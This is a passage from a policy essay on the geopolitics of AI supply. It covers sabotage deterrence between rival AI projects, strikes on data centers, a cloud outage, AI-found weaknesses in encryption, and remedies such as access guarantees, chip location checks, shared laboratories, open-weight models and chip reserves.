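Suppose a war would be half as bad as the rival's victory, sabotage would lead to war 20 percent of the time, and sabotage would work half the time. An attack would make sense once q passed 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 20 percent. If the developer could move its training to other sites, so that sabotage worked only 10 percent of the time, the threshold would rise to 100 percent. Concentrating compute in a few huge sites therefore makes sabotage more tempting. It also makes the threat of sabotage more credible, which is the paper's aim.

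Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI progress for MAIM to work. Satellite images can show cooling towers, but not whether researchers have found a better algorithm. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that intelligence agencies would miss real breakthroughs and react to false ones. Hendrycks has replied that AI companies have thousands of employees and weak security, so spies could learn a good deal. He is probably right today, but the companies are under pressure to improve their security, and each improvement would weaken MAIM.

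Timing a strike on a rival's AI project is even harder. A government that strikes early may be attacking a harmless project. If it waits for clear proof of danger, the rival may already have copies of the model in several places. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the time between the early stage, when the danger is uncertain, and the point when those copies exist.

Escalation may be the most serious problem with MAIM. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warned that MAIM could encourage preemptive attacks. Nuclear deterrence relies on the victim's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, possibly against a nuclear-armed country, over something that hasn't happened yet.

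The history of nuclear programs gives some evidence about how states behave in that position. Some have sabotaged nuclear programs preventively. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the 1981 raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons program that it had not yet committed to. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. States have mostly used force of this kind against much weaker opponents, so covert interference with AI training seems much more likely than missile strikes, at least between the United States and China. There is no public evidence that any government has disabled a rival's frontier AI project.

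### Drones and data centers

Missiles and drones have already hit commercial data centers, though for a different reason. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, Iran struck targets across the Gulf. On March 1, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Banks and a ride-hailing app in the Emirates had service problems.

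Iran's Fars news agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to determine how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. That may have been a justification after the fact, but the laws of war make it hard to dismiss entirely. An attacker may target a building only if its use contributes effectively to military action, its destruction offers a definite military advantage, and the harm to civilians is not excessive. A cloud data center may serve an army and a hospital from the same room, and outsiders usually can't tell which customers it serves.

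The strikes also defeated the usual protection against failure. Amazon divides a cloud region into separate groups of data centers, called availability zones, each with its own power. The region in the Emirates has three. If each had a 1 percent chance of being down on a given day, independently of the others, the chance of losing two or more that day would be about 0.03 percent. Fires and power cuts are often independent enough for that calculation to be useful, but an attacker can choose to hit two zones on the same morning.

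These strikes are good evidence that a war can spread to data centers, but not that data centers cause wars, since Iran and the United States had fought over other things. The Gulf states still have a new problem, because the large American-supplied AI sites they want to host would give enemies of the United States more targets on their soil.

However, a small state under attack can be safer keeping its data with a global cloud provider than in a building at home. Russia hit a Ukrainian government data center with a missile early in the 2022 invasion, but by then Ukraine had begun to copy its records to American companies' clouds abroad, where Russia could not bomb them without attacking a NATO country. A state that does this has to trust the provider.

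### What one bad night at Amazon showed

An accident gives the best measure of how many people a single cloud region can affect. Late on October 19, 2025, two automated programs in Amazon's Virginia region interfered with each other and erased the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but full recovery took about 15 hours because so many systems had failed or fallen behind in the meantime.

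Downdetector, a site where users report faults, received over 17 million reports from more than 60 countries. Snapchat, Signal, a large British bank and the British tax authority all had problems. Some foreign customers had never chosen Amazon's Virginia data centers but depended on them because Amazon ran certain global functions there, or because one of their suppliers relied on them. CyberCube, a firm that analyzes cyber risk for insurers, put the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, far below the estimates for Taiwan.

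The disruption from a deliberate attack could last longer, because the attacker can strike again after the first repair. But fewer states would want to try, because disabling the Virginia region would also hurt dozens of countries with no part in the dispute, including some of the attacker's friends, and might turn them into enemies. China would have to consider that risk because it has trading partners to lose. The restraint is weakest for states like North Korea, which have much less to lose and already act most recklessly online.

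### Secret weaknesses in encryption

Unlike a data center, which is a visible target, an advantage in knowledge can stay secret. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other agencies also said the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

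Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies had told the US government and would not publish their methods. They said the new post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that they were moving their own systems to them by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. The weaknesses are unrelated to an attack on lattice cryptography, one basis for the new standards, that Anthropic had published on November 30. That attack would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist.

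The danger to peace is that one state may be able to read others' secrets while they can't tell whether it is doing so. They may then assume the worst about plans they thought were private. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted messages to decrypt later, and other governments will suspect the NSA of the same. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule gives the time a government has. Secrets are exposed if

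X + Y > Z

where X is how long they must stay secret, Y is how long the move to new encryption takes, and Z is the time until somebody can break the old kind. Suppose that a foreign ministry needs ten years of secrecy and four years to move, and that a rival will be able to break its encryption in six. A cable sent today would be exposed for the last four of its ten years, and one sent just before the move finished would be exposed for eight. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, while some US agencies have until 2035.

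### What other states can infer

The companies withheld their methods, but a foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from what they and others said. The most valuable fact is that weaknesses exist, because mathematicians search harder for something they know is there. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, as telling people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Those are the two main public-key systems, which let strangers exchange secrets online. The NSA also suggests longer RSA keys as a stopgap. That could mean any attack becomes much harder as keys grow, or it could just be ordinary caution, since the NSA doesn't say in its guidance that anyone has broken RSA.

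That two companies succeeded separately is also informative. Suppose that a government thought it equally likely that such discoveries were hard, with a 5 percent chance for each leading lab in a given year, or fairly easy, with a 60 percent chance. After two successes, the probability that they are fairly easy would be

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.05²) ≈ 99%

It should then expect a third lab with similar models to succeed more often than not. This estimate is too high, because the two companies' models or researchers surely share some ideas, but the direction is right.

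Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a few AI laboratories. She supports careful disclosure by companies but not slower research, which she says would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. After The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, they quoted her view approvingly in a joint statement. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the labs want to continue their research, so all of them have a stake in this conclusion. Still, Chinese developers' best models are only months behind, and most of the world will take years to replace its encryption.

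A lack of compute may delay rivals longer than secrecy does. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that the companies described a plausible attack on encryption that would need more computing power than they had used. If so, a state that rediscovered the mathematics might still lack the chips to use it. The American lead in compute would then matter more than the lead in models, and a rival would have another reason to resent the chip controls.

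Some American allies learned more about the discovery than others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was valid but would not name the algorithms. EU countries worried that Washington was not giving them full information, according to a Politico story summarized by the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo (2026). Their officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable facts.

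It is much less clear that any of this leads to conflict. Governments have tried to read each other's messages for centuries, and a state that knows its rival is not preparing an attack has less reason to panic. In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the coordination between the companies and the government a positive sign. The danger would be greatest if a state feared for the security of the communications that control its nuclear weapons. No public evidence suggests that the weaknesses extend to those communications.

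Any country can also use the post-quantum standards as a remedy, because they are public and cryptographers from many countries helped design and test them. But a suspicious government that adopted them would still be taking advice on encryption from the NSA. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the agency had promoted a random number generator with a secret weakness. China began asking for proposals for its own post-quantum standards in 2025.

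## What could reduce distrust while few still hold the technology

A few companies and states will probably control the supply of chips and frontier models for years, so a remedy for distrust has to work while most countries still depend on them. It can lower the chance of a cut-off, the harm a cut-off would do, or the fear of one. Fear matters separately because each state uses its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong, to decide whether to hedge against a cut-off.

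People who think concentration breeds distrust mostly want guarantees and substitutes. Those who think concentration can make the world safer prefer to monitor the few who hold the technology, and those who fear private control want more suppliers.

| Remedy | Chance of a cut-off | Harm from a cut-off | Fear of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access guarantee | Lower, if someone enforces it | Lower, if it requires notice | Lower, if customers believe it |
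| Location and usage checks | Lower, where the supplier fears smuggling | Unchanged | Lower only if the supplier promises something in return |
| Remote disabling of chips | Uncertain | Much higher | Higher |
| Shared laboratory | Possibly higher for chips | Lower for models | Lower for models |
| Open-weight models, portable work | Unchanged | Lower for ordinary uses | Lower |

### What a guarantee could promise

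A company can't promise to disobey its own government, so a guarantee against an American order has to come from the United States, as a law or a treaty.

No government would promise never to cut anyone off, but one could list the permitted grounds for a cutoff, require written evidence, give customers a right of appeal, and set a notice period except in emergencies. Notice reduces the harm from a cutoff. If 90 days' warning let state B in the earlier example avoid half its loss, it would hedge only if the yearly risk of a cutoff were above 12 percent, rather than 6 percent.

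One example is the law that Anthropic called for in June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wanted any decision to block a model to be "grounded in technical facts", and noted that the letter it had received that day gave no specific details of the security concern. A law that required such details would reduce the number of hasty orders, which affect both foreign and American customers.

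It would not guarantee foreigners anything, though, because Congress could write a clear and fair procedure that still let the president exclude every non-American. An ally would need a further clause that treated its citizens like Americans unless there was evidence against a particular user. Anthropic was also asking for rules that would protect its own business.

ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation in Geneva, proposes a treaty that would combine safety rules with access to AI. The binding rules would cover only the most powerful systems and extreme risks, such as loss of control or biological attacks. In return, countries would get help to adapt open models and pool regional compute. ICT4Peace argues that few states would accept the rules without access. That is plausible, but the help would do little for a bank in Frankfurt that relies on a closed American model.

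Enforcement is the hardest part of any agreement not to cut off foreign customers. American courts could enforce a statute if it let those customers sue, but a case may take longer than the cut-off, and a later Congress could repeal the law. Arbitrators could award compensation, which would reduce the customer's loss but not restore the service.

### Why a supplier might bind itself

A supplier that limits its own power to cut customers off may keep more of them. In the earlier example of five states, four built their own supply when they put the yearly risk of a cutoff at 10 percent. If a law limiting cutoffs lowered their estimate to 4 percent, only the state with the most to lose would still build its own. The supplier would keep the other three as customers, along with most of its leverage over them in a real emergency, but it could no longer threaten to cut them off in a tariff dispute.

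The law can have some effect even if other governments don't fully believe in it. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points come from security emergencies, which the law would still allow, and 6 from political pressure, which it would forbid. A government that thought there was only an even chance that the president would obey would put the risk at 4 + 6/2 = 7 percent. State B would still hedge, but states C and D, with thresholds of 7.5 and 9 percent, would not.

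Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, doubts that anything binds the current US administration. He writes that the presidency claims supreme power over the executive branch, that Congress is frozen, and that economic incentives don't restrain decisions made for immediate domestic reasons. If he is right, a guarantee would be worth little until American politics changed. Even so, breaking a law is more visible than sending a company a letter, and repealing one takes time, so customers would probably get more warning than they did in June 2026.

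### What happened to guaranteed nuclear fuel

Governments have tried to guarantee supply before, with nuclear fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur reactors for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress barred fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to international inspectors. American deliveries stopped within a few years, but the reactors kept running because France took over the supply. Having a second supplier protected India better than the contract did.

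A later scheme relies on a physical reserve instead of a promise. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has kept a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. It can hold 90 tonnes, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A country that accepts the agency's inspections can buy from the bank if its usual supply fails and it cannot find another seller.

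An AI equivalent of a nuclear fuel bank would be a neutral institution that held a copy of a closed model and released it to customers after an unjustified cut-off. The comparison fails in several ways. Uranium keeps for decades, but a deposited model would fall behind the frontier within months. A thief who copied the model would have all of it, whereas a uranium thief gets only a limited quantity. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, while customers lose a closed model as soon as their access is cut off. American export rules would still apply to a model held abroad, so Washington would have to license the deposit in advance and give up the right to revoke that license.

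### Checks built into chips

Suppliers sometimes refuse chips because they can't tell where the chips will end up or who will use them. Better evidence could give them less reason to refuse. Ansari rates how ready the main tools are:

| Function | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Servers time a chip's replies | Near-term in software, but strong protection against tampering needs research |
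| Usage reporting | Cloud companies report their records, or chips count their own calculations | Cloud records are usable now, but secure meters in chips need research |
| Licensing | A chip needs a renewed digital permit to keep running | Needs research |
| Remote disabling | The issuer withholds the permit | Needs research, and politically speculative |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most

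d = 300 × t / 2 kilometers

away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 750 kilometers away. From Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, the answer would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow a reply but can't speed it up. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years.

Usage reports are easier to evade, because a customer can divide its work among several cloud companies. Ansari cites an analysis in which a training run big enough to produce BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, could pass as 58 small ones. Companies would have to share their records to detect this, but sharing them would also reveal more about their customers' business.

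Chips with meters or permits face a different problem, since their owners can take them apart. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, because a state with a specialized laboratory could alter a few chips but hardly thousands. Inspectors only need to be able to find traces of tampering, much as the IAEA relies on evidence that someone has broken a seal.

Malaysia is one of the five countries covered by the November license requirement. Location checks could show that chips sent there had stayed in the country. If Washington agreed to drop the license requirement in exchange, the checks would lower the chance of a refusal. Otherwise, Malaysia would give its supplier more information and get nothing in return.

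### Why an off switch makes distrust worse

Under an export ban today, a country keeps the chips it already owns. Remote disabling would remove that protection. In a design by RAND Corporation researchers, a chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance once its permit expired. A country with 100,000 such chips would be left with the computing power of 1,000. The loss would be as sudden as losing access to a closed model.

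The switch might still make some sales more likely, because an exporter would worry less about a buyer it could later cut off. But the buyer would risk a much greater loss if relations soured, and Ansari expects many states to find the arrangement unacceptable for this reason. The IAEA, by contrast, inspects countries with their consent and can't turn off their reactors.

Several governments could share control of the switch, but the voting rule would matter enormously. Suppose that five governments each have an independent 5 percent chance of wanting a country's chips off in a given year. If all five must approve each renewal, the chance that the chips stop is

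1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If instead three of the five must agree before anyone can disable the chips, the figure is about 0.1 percent. Allies often act together, so the real gap would be smaller. Some proposals require unanimous or majority approval for a chip to keep operating, and under a unanimous rule any one member could stop the chip. Nobody has worked out a detailed design for shared control.

### A shared laboratory

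Middle powers could also combine their money and chips to build a frontier model that no outsider could withdraw. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that these countries must otherwise choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind without it. It points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. These researchers are potential recruits, but the figure doesn't show how many would join.

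Leicht estimates the idea would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, though he says his figures could be off by a lot. Around $275 to $300 billion would pay for 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the data centers to hold them. Staff would cost about $65 billion, and another $80 billion would be spent to keep the support of voters and local industries, for example through cheaper electricity. The rest would mainly buy existing AI companies, rent computing power at first and pay for energy.

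The shared laboratory's data centers would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, including power for cooling. Epoch AI usually assumes that a site's total power is 1.2 to 1.4 times its computing hardware's, which would leave the laboratory 3.6 to 5 gigawatts for hardware. That is about three and a half to five times the hardware power of the largest site in November, New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic and which had about 1.04 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The laboratory would have only about twice the capacity planned for a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin by 2028.

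Existing plans are much smaller. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that in July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven large AI data centers, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. The total, about $35 billion, is 7 percent of Leicht's estimate. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five such sites by 2027, but the first will probably open around mid-2028.

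A shared model would still need computing power for training. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, put Europe's working AI compute at about a tenth of America's. They think countries could combine their compute through distributed training, in which data centers in different places work on one model. This would not increase the total number of chips, and developers have not yet shown that the newest methods work for the largest models.

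### Would Washington allow it?

The shared laboratory would have to buy its chips from an American company. Leicht expects Washington to try to stop it, and proposes that the members respond by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. Brookings opposes this threat because it would invite the confrontation the plan is meant to avoid. It recommends a more modest program for factories, hospitals and power grids, though this would still cost several hundred billion dollars.

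Brookings has the better argument for a project of that kind, which Washington could tolerate. A laboratory built to match America's best models would need stronger protection, and threats could make both sides less willing to rely on each other. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter saying countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It isn't known whether the department sent it. The immediate target was China's AI organization, but the wording could also cover a project among American allies.

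Washington could also offer individual members a better deal. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns of such bilateral offers, and Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He would have members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure. That would make them newly dependent on one another.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting more cheaply, with about four national laboratories and existing open models. Leicht thinks a laboratory a few months behind the frontier is pointless as protection, because countries can import the best models unless America shuts them out, in which case second-best models won't be good enough. But this argument leaves out short or partial cut-offs, the only kind allies have experienced so far. In a 19-day cut-off, for example, a slightly older model could keep a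 tax office running.

Another drawback of the laboratory is that it would add a developer to the race, which usually raises the risk of disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a public partnership would face less commercial pressure and give its members a say in how their model is trained, but they concede that this wouldn't automatically make the partnership careful.

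### Models that nobody can withdraw

Open-weight models are the cheapest way to guard against losing access to a closed one. The think tank ORF Middle East judges Chinese open-weight models now good enough for most business work, at a fraction of the price of closed American ones. Leicht recommends in *Import Imperatives* combining domestic models somewhat behind the frontier with import deals with several suppliers.

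An openly released model only partly protects its user from dependence on foreign suppliers. Its license may forbid some uses, as Meta's license for Llama did for most military purposes. The user still needs chips to run the model, and it stops improving unless the user can retrain it. Singh and Sengupta point out that updates and connections to outside services can gradually make a domestic system dependent on foreigners again.

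A customer can prepare for the loss of a cloud provider by keeping its data and software in forms that work elsewhere. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates training as hard to move because thousands of chips have to work closely in sync. The work of running a finished model is easier to move, and analysis that isn't urgent is easiest.

Portability works better when one customer leaves than when a whole continent does. If all European customers left the three big foreign hyperscalers at once, European providers, which hold about 15 percent of the market, would need to grow to nearly six times their current size. A ministry that plans to switch to a local provider should therefore check how many other ministries plan to use the same one.

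### Why a chip reserve is unlike an oil reserve

Brookings suggests that middle powers buy chips together and keep some in reserve. Oil importers did something similar after the 1973 crisis. According to Yew and colleagues, the producing states' new control over oil had seemed to threaten the sovereignty of Western industrial countries. The International Energy Agency, founded in 1974, requires members that import oil to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports.

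Unlike stored oil, stored chips quickly lose value compared with newer ones. If a country stored enough chips to meet half its needs, and those needs grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's compute, the reserve would cover 19 percent of them after one year and 7 percent after two.

Chips also have an advantage over oil, since using them doesn't consume them. A country that runs its chips already has a reserve against an export ban, and gets some benefit in the meantime. Storing enough spares to replace failures makes sense, but beyond that the money would usually be better spent on chips in use.

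### The security objection to open models

If someone finds a dangerous use for an open-weight model, its developer can't recall it or make every user install a fix. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to release models that could help with attacks, which would widen the gap between open and closed models.

The objection is strong for models that can find and exploit serious software flaws, because attackers could use them before hospitals and power companies had fixed those flaws. It is much weaker for models that translate documents or answer tax questions. A developer could delay release until defenders had used the model to fix the worst flaws. The delay would matter little to a tax office, but a cybersecurity agency needs the newest abilities before attackers get them. Open models are therefore a poor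 fallback for the agency, which most needs guaranteed access to closed ones.
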